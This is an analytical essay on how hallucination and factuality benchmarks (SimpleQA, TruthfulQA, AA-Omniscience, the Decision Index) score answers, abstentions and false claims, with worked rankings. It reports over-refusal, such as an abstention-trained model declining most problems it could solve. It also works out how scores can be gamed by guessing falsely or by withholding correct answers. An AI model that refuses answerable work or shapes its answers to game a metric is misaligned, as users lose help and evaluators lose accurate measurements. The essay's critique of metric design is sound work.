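The F-score, called the F-measure in older work, comes from research on search engines. Accuracy corresponds roughly to recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds), and attempted accuracy to precision (the share of its results that are relevant). In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) traces the measure's popularity to a 1979 textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen and to the competitions that adopted it. Powers thinks the measure rests on a mistake and is unsuitable for most of its uses.

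One of Powers's complaints is that guessing can raise the F-score. Developers of programs that label words by part of speech often made a program guess instead of using proper statistical methods. The word "water", for example, is a noun about 90% of the time. A program that always labels it a noun, without using the rest of the sentence, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%. Its F-score is about 95%, which can be higher than the score of a better program.

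Powers also objects to averaging. Recall is a share of the relevant items and precision is a share of the predictions, but an F-score is a share of a total between the two, which doesn't correspond to any actual set of items. System B's F-score of 0.525, for example, is 42 out of 80, and the test has no group of 80 questions.

The other criticisms matter less for factual questions. Powers notes that 1 − F is not a proper mathematical distance, which causes problems in clustering but not on a leaderboard. The F-measure also ignores true negatives, the items that a program rightly leaves out. SimpleQA has none, because every question has an answer and declining is never the ideal reply. Powers's preferred replacement, Informedness, requires negative cases, so it does not fit such a test. It adds recall on the positive cases to recall on the negative ones and subtracts 1, which gives the always-a-noun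 program a score of 0. The objection about true negatives does apply to a test that includes unanswerable questions, because the F-measure would not count correct refusals.

Even Powers allows that the measure is "not unreasonable" if only one class matters. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F\**, also find it reasonable to combine precision and recall, since the two capture complementary aspects of performance, and they offer a transformation of the score that is easier to interpret. The score also has a practical use for language models, because training a model to make fewer false claims can make it refuse too much. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), which tests a method for reducing hallucination, reports SimpleQA's F-score for this reason, alongside the separate percentages. The score is low for a model that has stopped answering, and it rises at least somewhat when a model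 replaces errors with abstentions.

This is a fair case for using the F-score instead of accuracy or attempted accuracy alone, but a weaker case for using it instead of a linear rule. The F-score's main attraction is that its users don't have to justify a penalty for wrong answers. It still applies one, though, and that penalty is smallest for the systems that are wrong most often.

### SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS Leaderboard

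*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA by Google researchers, keeps the F-score as the headline figure. The researchers cut the test to 1,000 questions, removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), corrected answers and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. They also count a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one as not attempted, whereas SimpleQA's original instructions marked an example of this kind as incorrect. This change helps models that hedge, because an abstention lowers the F-score less than a false answer.

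Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 13 models, with an F-score of 55.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 was second with 52.3, just ahead of OpenAI's earlier model o3 with 51.9. o3 was second by accuracy, with 51.6% against GPT-5's 50.9%. GPT-5 declined about 5% of the questions and o3 under 1%, so GPT-5's share of correct answers was 0.7 points lower, but its share of false answers was 4 points lower. The gaps in F-score and accuracy are too small to show much about which model is better, since the sampling error on 1,000 questions is about three points either way.

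Further down the table, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly equal F-scores, 28.3 and 28.2, but very different rates of false answers. Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions, answering 19.2% correctly and 16.3% falsely. Gemini attempted 96.9%, answering 27.8% correctly and 69.1% falsely. On the F-score, Gemini's additional correct answers, about nine per 100 questions, offset its 53 additional false ones. The net scores are +3 for Claude and −41 for Gemini.

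Attempted accuracy has the opposite flaw. It ranks Claude Opus 4 second of the 13 models, at 54.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-5, even though GPT-5 answered more than two and a half times as many questions correctly.

Google's later and larger project puts accuracy first. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four benchmarks, and a model's overall score is its average accuracy across them. One of the four, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. For this benchmark Cheng and colleagues also publish the F-score, attempted accuracy and the share of questions on which a model hedged. Gemini 3 Pro leads on every measure except the hedging rate, but the order of three models below it depends on the measure. (The false share here comes from dividing accuracy by attempted accuracy and subtracting the correct share.)

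| Model | Correct | False | Hedged | Attempted accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 33.5% | 7.9% | 63.6% | 60.9 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 40.9% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 30.9% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 59.7 |

Among these three models, GPT-5 ranks last by accuracy, second by F-score and first by attempted accuracy. Ranking it above o3, as the F-score does, is right unless false answers are almost harmless, because GPT-5's false-answer rate is 10 points lower and its correct-answer rate is only 1.3 points lower. Grok 4 has a slightly higher F-score than GPT-5, but their net scores are nearly equal, at 25.0 and 24.8, and GPT-5 scores higher if the penalty for a false answer is much above 1.

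On the benchmark that lets models search the web, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first and GPT-5 second by both accuracy and F-score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the highest attempted accuracy, 89.7%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly is 14 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's.

Publishers do not always quote the headline figure of their own benchmark. Google DeepMind's leaderboard announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), also reports results on SimpleQA Verified, but as accuracy, which rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some developers use a net score. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct answers but also more false ones, so its net score is slightly lower. An F-score might well have shown an improvement, since extra answers can raise it even when fewer than half of them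 are right.

Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified independently and reports accuracy, which it considers easier to interpret. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 used to decline 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that there was no penalty for being wrong and that they should give their best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. If a model answers every question, its accuracy, attempted accuracy and F-score are equal, and the test no longer measures whether the model can tell what it doesn't know.

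## TruthfulQA: multiplying truthfulness by informativeness

In TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, graders judge separately whether each reply is truthful and whether it is informative. Many later papers multiply the percentage of truthful replies by the percentage of informative ones to get a single score. A system can often raise that score by replacing "I don't know" with a false answer.

### Design and first results

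*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues expected errors like this because a model trained to imitate text from the web learns popular falsehoods along with facts. They tested their first questions on the same model and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on it.

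TruthfulQA counts a reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment", "I don't know" and true but irrelevant remarks all qualify. A model that gave no comment on every question would be perfectly truthful, so graders also judge whether a reply is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) also used TruthfulQA and reproduces its instructions to raters, under which potentially relevant information makes an answer informative even if the information is false.

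The best-performing model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to be truthful, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A graduate student with web access, who answered 250 of the questions, was truthful on 94%. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the student. False but informative answers made up 42% of the model's answers and 6% of the student's.

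Larger models were generally less truthful. With the default prompt, the smallest GPT-3 in the test was truthful on 37% of the questions and the largest on 20%. But the smallest was informative on only 73%, against 98% for the largest, so some of its advantage in truthfulness came from replies that told the user nothing. (Asked about the mirror, one small model explained that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.)

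### The joint share and the product

There are two ways to combine the truthfulness and informativeness judgements. The joint share is the percentage of replies that are both truthful and informative. The product is the percentage of truthful replies multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The two figures differ because truthfulness and informativeness aren't statistically independent. An abstention is truthful but uninformative, while a false answer is usually informative.

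To see how far apart they are, suppose that every attempted answer is informative and every abstention is not. The joint share is then simply c, the accuracy. The share of truthful replies is 1 − i, and the share of informative replies is c + i. Their product is

(1 − i) × (c + i) = c + i − i × (c + i)

= c + i × (1 − c − i)

= c + i × a

The product is therefore higher than the joint share by i × a, the false-claim rate times the abstention rate. System B from the running example has 42 correct answers, 18 false ones and 40 abstentions, so its joint share is 0.42 and its product is 0.42 + 0.18 × 0.40 = 0.492.

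The difference disappears for a system that never abstains or is never wrong. It is only 0.4 points for the graduate student, whose answers are 6% false and 7% truthful but uninformative, but it is 15 points for GPT-3 with the helpful prompt, which is enough to change a ranking. Lin and colleagues ran the largest GPT-3 with six prompts, and the products below come from their figures. The last column uses the fact that two groups of replies must overlap by at least the sum of their percentages minus 100.

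| Prompt | Truthful | Informative | Product | Joint share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (told to be truthful) | 58.1% | 63.3% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| Chat | 47.4% | 75.0% | 35.6% | 22.4% |
| Long-form (as in a blog post) | 35.7% | 87.0% | 31.1% | 22.7% |
| No prompt | 28.9% | 94.0% | 27.2% | 22.9% |
| Trivia questions (the default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| Harmful (conspiracy theories) | 12.5% | 97.7% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

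The helpful prompt has the highest product, but its joint share equals the minimum of 21.4%. It therefore ranks fourth by joint share, behind the long-form prompt (which ranks first), the chat prompt and no prompt. Telling GPT-3 to be truthful made it abstain more and assert fewer falsehoods, which may well be an improvement, but it did not produce more answers that were both true and informative.

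The simplifying assumption does not hold exactly in real data, because some replies are both false and uninformative. The grading guide's examples include a reply saying both that you should wash chicken before cooking it and that you should not. If w is the share of such replies, and i now counts only the false answers that are informative, the product becomes c + i × a − c × w. The correction is usually small. GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model that often produced nonsense, gave about 12% false and uninformative replies. Its product is 24% and its joint share, c, is about 10%, so the correction lowers the product by only about one point.

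A reply can also be uninformative without being an abstention. "You smash a mirror" is a true but uninformative answer to the mirror question, so it counts the same as an abstention in the formula. An abstention can count as informative if the question is unanswerable. For example, the grading guide gives "I have no comment" full marks for informativeness when the question is who won the 2032 presidential election, since nobody could say more.

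### Which papers report which

Lin and colleagues report both the joint share and a "truth*info" score, whose name may have caused some of the later confusion. They multiplied each reply's truth and informativeness scores, both between 0 and 1, and averaged the products over all questions. This average equals the joint share if every score is 0 or 1, but it does not equal the product of the two overall percentages.

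Several later papers test ways of making a model more truthful without retraining it from scratch. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. They call true*informative the benchmark's main metric and describe it as "a product of scalar truthful and informative scores", which could mean either calculation. *Truth Forest* (2023) uses the product of the percentages, as its worked example multiplies 80% by 90% to get 72%. *LoFiT* (2024) also uses the product to measure overall quality.

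Other papers describe one calculation and report the other. In an appendix, *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) describes its T×I score as the share of responses that are both truthful and informative. However, its baseline for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is 66.00% truthful and 57.28% informative, with a score of 37.81%, which is the product of the two, allowing for rounding. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite mismatch. An appendix calls the score a product, but one version of Mistral has 59.4% truthful replies, 81.1% informative replies and a score of 40.9%. The product would be 48.2%, so the reported figure looks like the share of replies that are both.

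Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, seem to have used both calculations in the same table. They compare three ways of choosing each next word: the model's usual procedure, an earlier method called contrastive decoding, and their own method, DoLa. These are the results for a 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's model LLaMA, with the last two columns worked out from the others:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Published score | Product | Joint share, at least |
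|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 43.1% | 31.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 26.5% |
| DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 52.1% | 48.8% |

The published score for contrastive decoding matches the product, while the other two scores are well below the product and within 0.3 points of the smallest possible joint share. In the published table, contrastive decoding scores five points higher than the usual procedure. It would score six points lower if the table used the product throughout, and probably about five points lower if it used the joint share throughout, unless contrastive decoding gave far more replies that were both false and uninformative than the other methods did. DoLa comes first in every case, but the published table understates its lead over contrastive decoding by mixing the two measures.

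Papers also use different graders. Lin and colleagues judged the replies themselves and also trained a version of GPT-3 to judge them, which agreed with their truth labels 90–96% of the time. Li and colleagues used such an automatic judge and found that it slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. OpenAI later withdrew the underlying model, so *LoFiT* used GPT-4 instead, while Subbalakshmi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they use the same formula.

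### How a false answer can raise the product

The false-claim rate and the abstention rate enter c + i × a in the same way, so swapping them leaves the product unchanged. The table keeps system B's 42 correct answers and varies what it does with the other 58 questions:

| Correct / false / abstained | Truthful | Informative | Product | Joint share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 / 0 / 58 | 100% | 42% | 0.420 | 0.42 |
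| 42 / 18 / 40 (system B) | 82% | 60% | 0.492 | 0.42 |
| 42 / 28 / 30 | 72% | 70% | 0.504 | 0.42 |
| 42 / 40 / 18 | 60% | 82% | 0.492 | 0.42 |
| 42 / 58 / 0 | 42% | 100% | 0.420 | 0.42 |

If system B replaces ten abstentions with false answers, its product rises from 0.492 to 0.504. A version that makes no false claims scores 0.420, the same as one that answers all 58 remaining questions falsely. The product is highest when the system answers 29 of those questions falsely and abstains on the other 29.

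The condition for a gain follows from the counts. Suppose a system has I false answers and A abstentions, and it turns k abstentions into false answers. The number of correct answers stays the same, so the product rises if

(I + k) × (A − k) > I × A

k × (A − I − k) > 0

A − I > k

Replacing k abstentions with false answers raises the product if the system initially has over k more abstentions than false answers. Since truthfulness is 1 − i and informativeness is 1 − a, this means that informativeness is initially lower than truthfulness by more than k questions. System B has 22 more abstentions than false answers, so replacing ten abstentions with false answers raises its product, and replacing 22 returns the product to its original value.

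With contrastive decoding in the LLaMA experiment, 81.5% of replies were truthful but only 45.0% were informative. If the model had replaced 18 abstentions per 100 questions with false answers, truthfulness would have fallen to 63.5% and informativeness would have risen to 63.0%, raising their product from 36.7% to 40.0%.

A guess that might be right is worth more still. Replacing one abstention with a correct answer raises the product in proportion to 1 − i, and replacing it with a false answer changes it in proportion to a − i. With a probability p of being right, answering pays on a long test if

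p × (1 − i) + (1 − p) × (a − i) > 0

p > (i − a) / (1 − a)

When a system abstains at least as often as it answers falsely, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the score. GPT-3 with the helpful prompt gave slightly more false answers than abstentions, so its break-even probability is (0.419 − 0.367)/0.633, or about 8%.

Li and colleagues defend the combined score because it stops a model from replying "I have no comment" to everything. Such a model scores zero because it is 0% informative. A model that answers every question falsely also scores zero. But a model that answers half the questions falsely and abstains on the rest is 50% truthful and 50% informative, so it scores 25% without a single correct answer. The F-score, by contrast, never rises when a false answer replaces an abstention.

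The joint share doesn't have this fault, because a false answer adds nothing to it. But like accuracy, it gives zero to both false answers and abstentions. The original truth*info average is slightly better. Under its grading guide, "I have no comment" on an answerable question gets 1 for truth and 0.1 for informativeness, so it earns 0.1 points. A fully correct answer earns 1 and a plainly false one earns 0, so the break-even probability is about 10%.

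*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) avoids the problem by giving credit for informativeness only to correct answers. Its training method favours specific answers over vague ones. "Honolulu" and "United States" are both true answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born, but "Honolulu" is more informative. In training, the most informative correct answer earns 1 point and less informative ones earn less, while an abstention earns 0 and a false answer earns −1, however specific it is. When Cohen and colleagues test their models on TruthfulQA, they report accuracy, attempted accuracy and the F-score instead of a product.

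### The multiple-choice versions

Most of these difficulties disappear in the multiple-choice versions of the benchmark, because a model cannot abstain. In one version, MC1, each question has one correct answer and several incorrect ones. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and the model gets the point if the correct answer is the most probable. In MC2, each question has several correct and several incorrect answers, and the score is the correct answers' share of the total probability. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 to two correct answers, and 0.03 and 0.04 to two incorrect ones, its MC2 score on that question is 0.03/0.10 = 0.3.

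With a fixed at zero, c + i × a equals c, so the product, the joint share and the accuracy on MC1 are all the same number. A model that would have said "I don't know" is scored on the listed answer to which it assigns the highest probability. For some questions the reference answer is "I have no comment", but choosing it counts as a correct answer, not an abstention. MC1 and MC2 therefore measure whether a model assigns more probability to true statements than to common falsehoods, but not whether it would have made those statements at all.

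Multiple-choice and free-answer tests can give different results for the same method. Contrastive decoding raised the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA's MC1 score from 31.7% to 33.0%. In free answers, it raised the share of "no comment" replies from 38% to 63%, a much larger change that the MC1 scores don't show.

Many testers now show the model all the options at once and ask it to pick one. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin explain that several incorrect options may be paraphrases of each other, so a model can beat chance by picking the odd one out. They recommend a new version with one correct and one incorrect answer of similar form and length. The relative scores of the models they tested were similar on both versions, so they think the older results are probably valid.

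### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use TruthfulQA, mainly to test new methods on fairly small open models. Subbalakshmi and colleagues, for example, tested five models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and reported the product, MC1 and MC2, among other measures. Their method penalises wording on which the model's internal layers disagree, and they set the strength of the penalty to the value that gave the highest product. At that value, 80.0% of replies were truthful and 62.8% were informative. A stronger penalty gave 81.0% and 60.4%, and so a lower product. Whether the stronger penalty was really worse depends on how harmful a false answer is, and choosing by the product meant accepting its fixed trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness.

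Their results also show how far off the assumption behind c + i × a can be. Graders judged only 66% of the baseline Llama model's replies informative, even with refusals excluded.

The benchmark is less useful for evaluating the strongest models. Evans and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on the new two-option version. They also found that the most generally capable models now tend to score highest, reversing the 2021 result, and noted that the test covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* page, part of a Stanford collection of benchmark data, lists the test as not saturated, but its results come from 150 models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models.

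Evaluation software often includes only the multiple-choice form. EvalScope's *TruthfulQA* documentation, for instance, lists MC1 and MC2 as the available formats. The "truthfulness" score from such a tool does not depend on how often the model would abstain.

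## Weighted mixtures of accuracy and the conditional hallucination rate

A leaderboard can also measure knowledge and guessing as two separate rates, then average them with fixed weights. In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10%, and what the company calls the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the conditional hallucination rate) counts for 5%. Eight other benchmarks make up the remaining 85%.

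### The publisher's reasons and the changing weights

When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, they described the conditional rate as a measure of how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. They found that high accuracy does not guarantee a low rate. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score mainly because it guessed less, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next mainly because they answered more questions correctly, a difference that the net score alone does not show. Accuracy and the conditional rate are also easier to average with other benchmarks than a net score is, because both run from 0 to 1 and a net score can be negative.

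The weights have changed twice. VentureBeat reported that accuracy and non-hallucination each counted for 6.25% of the index in version 4.0, released in January 2026. It argued that weighting hallucination separately addresses a persistent worry among businesses in regulated fields such as healthcare and law. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for non-hallucination in version 4.1. The announcement explains a general shift towards tasks that take models many steps with tools, but not why accuracy should count twice as much as non-hallucination.

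Version 4.2 raised the weights to 10% and 5% in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) wanted to give more weight to private test sets, which are harder for developers to game, and AA-Omniscience is one of them. That is a reason to give the benchmark a larger share of the index, but it does not bear on the two-to-one ratio. The weights stayed the same when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5.0 in October, and Artificial Analysis lists them again in the methodology for version 5.0.1, from November. (A version 5.0.2 has since followed.)

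Artificial Analysis uses other ratios in its indexes for particular professions. Its legal index gives legal knowledge 35% and non-hallucination 10%, to reward models that avoid "fabricated case cites or invented statutes". The healthcare index uses 30% and 10%, and the finance index 30% and 5%. The engineering index gives 35% to knowledge and nothing to non-hallucination. These weights reflect how often each ability comes up in the field's work, which is different from how much harm a false answer does there. An engineer may rarely need to recall a load limit, but a wrong one could cause serious harm.

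### Scores for the four example systems

Write h for the conditional hallucination rate, i/(1 − c), and v1 and v2 for the two weights. The mixture is

score = v1 × c + v2 × (1 − h)

Dividing the index's weights of 10% and 5% by their total gives v1 = 2/3 and v2 = 1/3 and makes the highest possible score 1. The table also shows the equal weights of version 4.0.

| System | Correct / false / abstained | h | Mixture, 2:1 | Mixture, 1:1 | Net score |
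|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 50 / 0 | 100% | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0 |
| B | 42 / 18 / 40 | 31% | 0.510 | 0.555 | 24 |
| C | 25 / 3 / 72 | 4% | 0.487 | 0.605 | 22 |
| D | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 |

With the two-to-one weights, the mixture ranks these systems in the same order as the net score, including the tie between A and D. Equal weights put the cautious system C first and give system D, which abstains on every question, half of the maximum score. The June 2026 change of ratio therefore reduced a large reward for abstaining but did not eliminate it. A model that declined every task in the current index would still score 5 out of 100.

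### Why the mixture is not linear

Since 1 − h equals a/(1 − c), the score is really

score = v1 × c + v2 × a / (1 − c)

The denominator of the conditional hallucination rate shrinks as accuracy grows, so each abstention adds more to the score. With the two-to-one weights, an abstention adds 1/3 of a point when accuracy is near zero, 2/3 when it is 50%, and about 1.6 points when it is 79%. The accuracy term adds 2/3 of a point for each correct answer at every level of accuracy.

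To find the break-even probability, suppose a system can either abstain or give an answer that has probability p of being right. On a long test, let one question be a small share d of the total. A correct answer raises c by d, which adds v1 × d to the score. It also shrinks the denominator of h, so h rises by about d × h/(1 − c). A false answer leaves c alone and raises h by d/(1 − c). Dividing by d, the changes in the score are

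correct answer: v1 − v2 × h / (1 − c)

false answer: −v2 / (1 − c)

Answering pays if the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p, is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − c gives

p × [v1(1 − c) − v2 × h] − (1 − p) × v2 > 0

p > v2 / (v1(1 − c) + v2(1 − h))

With the two-to-one weights, the break-even probability is 33% for system D, 41% for system C and 54% for system B. For system A it is 100%, so withdrawing any answer that was less than certain to be correct would raise its score. The F-score's threshold also rises with a system's performance but, unlike the mixture's, never exceeds 50%.

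The effect is most extreme near the top of the scale. Suppose one system answers 99 questions correctly and one falsely, while another answers 50 correctly and abstains on the other 50. The first has a conditional hallucination rate of 100% and scores 0.660, while the second has a rate of 0% and scores 0.667. A linear rule would rank the second system higher only if the penalty for a false answer exceeded the credit for 49 correct ones.

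### When a correct answer lowers the score

A correct answer adds v1 to the score but takes away v2 × h/(1 − c). The second amount is larger when

h > (v1/v2) × (1 − c)

In that case, replacing an abstention with a correct answer lowers the mixture. The break-even probability is above 100%, so abstaining scores better however confident the model is.

The leading model on AA-Omniscience is in this position. Claude Fable 5.2, with about 79 correct answers, 12 false ones and 9 abstentions per 100 questions, has an h of 12/21, or 0.571, which is higher than 2 × 0.21 = 0.42. Turning one abstention into a correct answer has this effect:

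before: (2/3) × 0.79 + (1/3) × (1 − 12/21) = 0.6695

after: (2/3) × 0.80 + (1/3) × (1 − 12/20) = 0.6667

The table compares this with three other changes to a single response out of 100:

| Change | Correct / false / abstained | Mixture | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 / 12 / 9 | 0.6695 | 67 |
| Abstention becomes correct | 80 / 12 / 8 | 0.6667 | 68 |
| Abstention becomes false | 79 / 13 / 8 | 0.6537 | 66 |
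| False answer becomes correct | 80 / 11 / 9 | 0.6833 | 69 |
| False answer becomes an abstention | 79 / 11 / 10 | 0.6854 | 68 |

The mixture score rises more when the system withdraws a false answer than when it corrects it. Withholding correct answers also raises the score, up to a point. If the system kept its 12 false answers but abstained on three questions it now gets right, its score would rise from 0.6695 to 0.6733.

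These figures ignore rounding and partly correct answers, but neither changes the direction of the result. The condition holds for every accuracy and net score that round to the published 79% and 67. The formula treats partly correct answers exactly like abstentions, so making one fully correct would also lower the score.

The effect on the whole index is small, because the mixture makes up only 15% of it. Correctly answering another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining would lower the model's index score by about 0.04 points. Since better knowledge probably helps on the other benchmarks, developers have little reason to hide correct answers. The incentive to abstain instead of answering falsely is somewhat stronger. Turning false answers into abstentions on 1% of the questions would add 0.24 points, and doing so for all 12% would add almost 3. When version 5.0 launched, the top three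 models were within three points of each other.

An earlier pair of Claude models had equal net scores but different mixture scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a conditional rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The newer model therefore gave about 1.8 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 1.8 more false ones, so both models had a net score of 43.4. On the two-to-one mixture, Fable 5.1 scores 0.539 and Fable 5 scores 0.557. With the weights then in use, this difference lowered the newer model's index score by about 0.2 points, though its overall score still rose by four. Fable 5.1 also meets the condition for the odd case, since 0.726 is more than 2 × 0.328. Fable 5 narrowly misses it, with a break-even probability of 95%.

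With equal weights, the problem appears at lower accuracy, because the condition becomes h > 1 − c. Gemini 3 Pro, with 54% accuracy and a conditional rate of 88%, was well past the limit of 0.46 under version 4.0. The two-to-one ratio would have raised that limit to 0.92, just above the model's rate. But the limit falls as accuracy rises, so newer models have reached it again.

### Inside the score or beside it

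The conditional rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, which neither accuracy nor the false-claim rate isolates. A model that learns more facts can make fewer false claims without getting any better at recognizing what it doesn't know. A model that knows little can also do well on the conditional rate. Artificial Analysis lists two Gemini 4 models with the lowest rates on the current test, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Someone building a system that looks up whatever the model can't answer would want to know the model's conditional rate.

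The conditional hallucination rate can mislead when it is part of a total score. LFM3-1.7B earns 4.6 of the 5 index points available for non-hallucination, while Claude Fable 5.2 earns about 2.1. The two rates are not directly comparable because they cover different questions. Fable 5.2's rate covers only the 21% of questions that it failed to answer correctly, which are probably among the hardest in the test. A weaker model's rate also covers many easier questions.

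Errors in the answer key also affect a strong model's rate more. If 3% of the key's answers were wrong, the same as Wei and colleagues' estimated share of flawed questions in SimpleQA, a system that knew everything and always answered could have a conditional hallucination rate of 100%. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and faulty questions for version 1.1 of its test, which should reduce this problem. Sampling error is also larger for strong models. For Fable 5.2, the rate depends on about 630 of the 3,000 questions, so its margin of error is roughly four points either way, compared with 1.5 points for accuracy.

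A mixture also doesn't show how a system reached its score. System B scores 0.510 with 42 correct answers, 18 false ones and 40 abstentions. A system that always answers and is right 76.5% of the time also scores 0.510, but its net score is 53, compared with 24 for system B. If the publisher reports both accuracy (c) and the conditional rate (h), readers can multiply h by 1 − c to get the false-claim rate and then apply whatever penalty suits their use.

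Category scores make a model's accuracy and hallucination rate even harder to see. Raschka, who runs an online gallery of model designs, uses the index's weights to calculate a score for each of its four categories. In the "General" category, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 40%, non-hallucination for 20% and the HLE-Diamond test for 40%. Mistral Large 4 scores 31.7 in this category. A model that declined every question would score 20, because it would get full marks for non-hallucination and zero on the rest.

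An index that needs two components could use 1 minus the false-claim rate instead:

score = v1 × c + v2 × (1 − i)

This is a linear rule with L = v2/v1. With the two-to-one weights, every system would have a penalty of half a point and a break-even probability of one in three, and a correct answer would always raise the score. Jackson and colleagues suggested the same penalty for a possible future version of their test. Keeping the current penalty of 1 would require equal weights on the two components.

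In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) chose a different kind of score for version 2 of its Decision Index. This index ranks "decision models", which pick from a fixed set of options and assign a probability to each. Let p be the probability that a model gives its chosen answer, and let r be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The question then scores

50 × (1 + r − (p − r)²)

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. At 30% confidence, a right answer scores 75.5 and a wrong one scores 45.5. The company reasons that users typically act on an answer if the model's confidence is above some threshold and otherwise pass the question to a person or a stronger model. The score averages the payoff over all possible thresholds, so nobody has to choose one.

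The Decision Score is closely related to the linear rules. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t at threshold t, a wrong answer loses t, and an unanswered question earns 0. These are the penalty rule's scores with L = t/(1 − t), multiplied by 1 − t. If the model answers whenever p is above t, its average score over all t from 0 to 1 is half of r − (p − r)². Multiplying this average by 100 and adding 50 gives the Decision Score.

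Each question's score depends only on the answer to that question and the confidence in it, so accuracy on other questions doesn't affect it. A model also gets the highest average score by reporting its real chance of being right. On the index's document test, Clef handled 36% of documents correctly and Celeris-1.1 Decision 24%, but their Decision Scores were equal because Celeris-1.1 Decision's confidence matched its results better.

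The Decision Index includes a multiple-choice version of AA-Omniscience with an "I don't know" option. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the non-hallucination rate for this version on separate charts alongside the Decision Score, which does not include them. Artificial Analysis could not use the Decision Score in the Intelligence Index without changing the AA-Omniscience test used there, because models write answers to open questions and are not asked how confident they are.

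## What an abstention is worth

A system that never answers scores zero under the rule c − L × i. When AA-Omniscience launched, only three of the 36 models scored higher, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with a net score of 4.8. A system that never answered would therefore have ranked fourth, ahead of 33 models, without showing any knowledge. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of their measure.

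### The silent system

The rank of a system that never answers depends on how hard the questions are. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them out on models from many laboratories to keep the set difficult. As a result, most models gave more false answers than correct ones. On easier questions, the silent system's score of zero is poor by comparison. In *TruthRL*, by Wei and colleagues, a small open model had a net score of 66.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any special training.

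Jackson and colleagues reply that the case is rare in practice, since all but one of the models attempted at least 65% of the questions. But the test was new, so developers had not yet had a chance to train models for it, and training a model to abstain can make it decline most of the questions it could have answered. R-Tuning, one of the methods that Wei and colleagues compared with their own, teaches a model to say "I don't know" when it can't answer a question. After R-Tuning on a different set of questions, the model declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. Its net score fell to −4.0, so the linear rule did reflect the damage on questions of this difficulty.

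Another reply is to deduct points for abstentions. If each one loses k points, the score becomes c − L × i − k × a. This is the three-weight rule with w2 = −k, so it ranks systems exactly as a plain penalty of (L − k)/(1 + k) would. With L = 1 and a deduction of a third of a point, that penalty is (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5, the lower value that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version of their test. The silent system would score −33 instead of 0, but its rank would be the same as with a half-point penalty and no deduction. The deduction therefore also encourages guessing, in this example by lowering the break-even probability from 50% to 33%.

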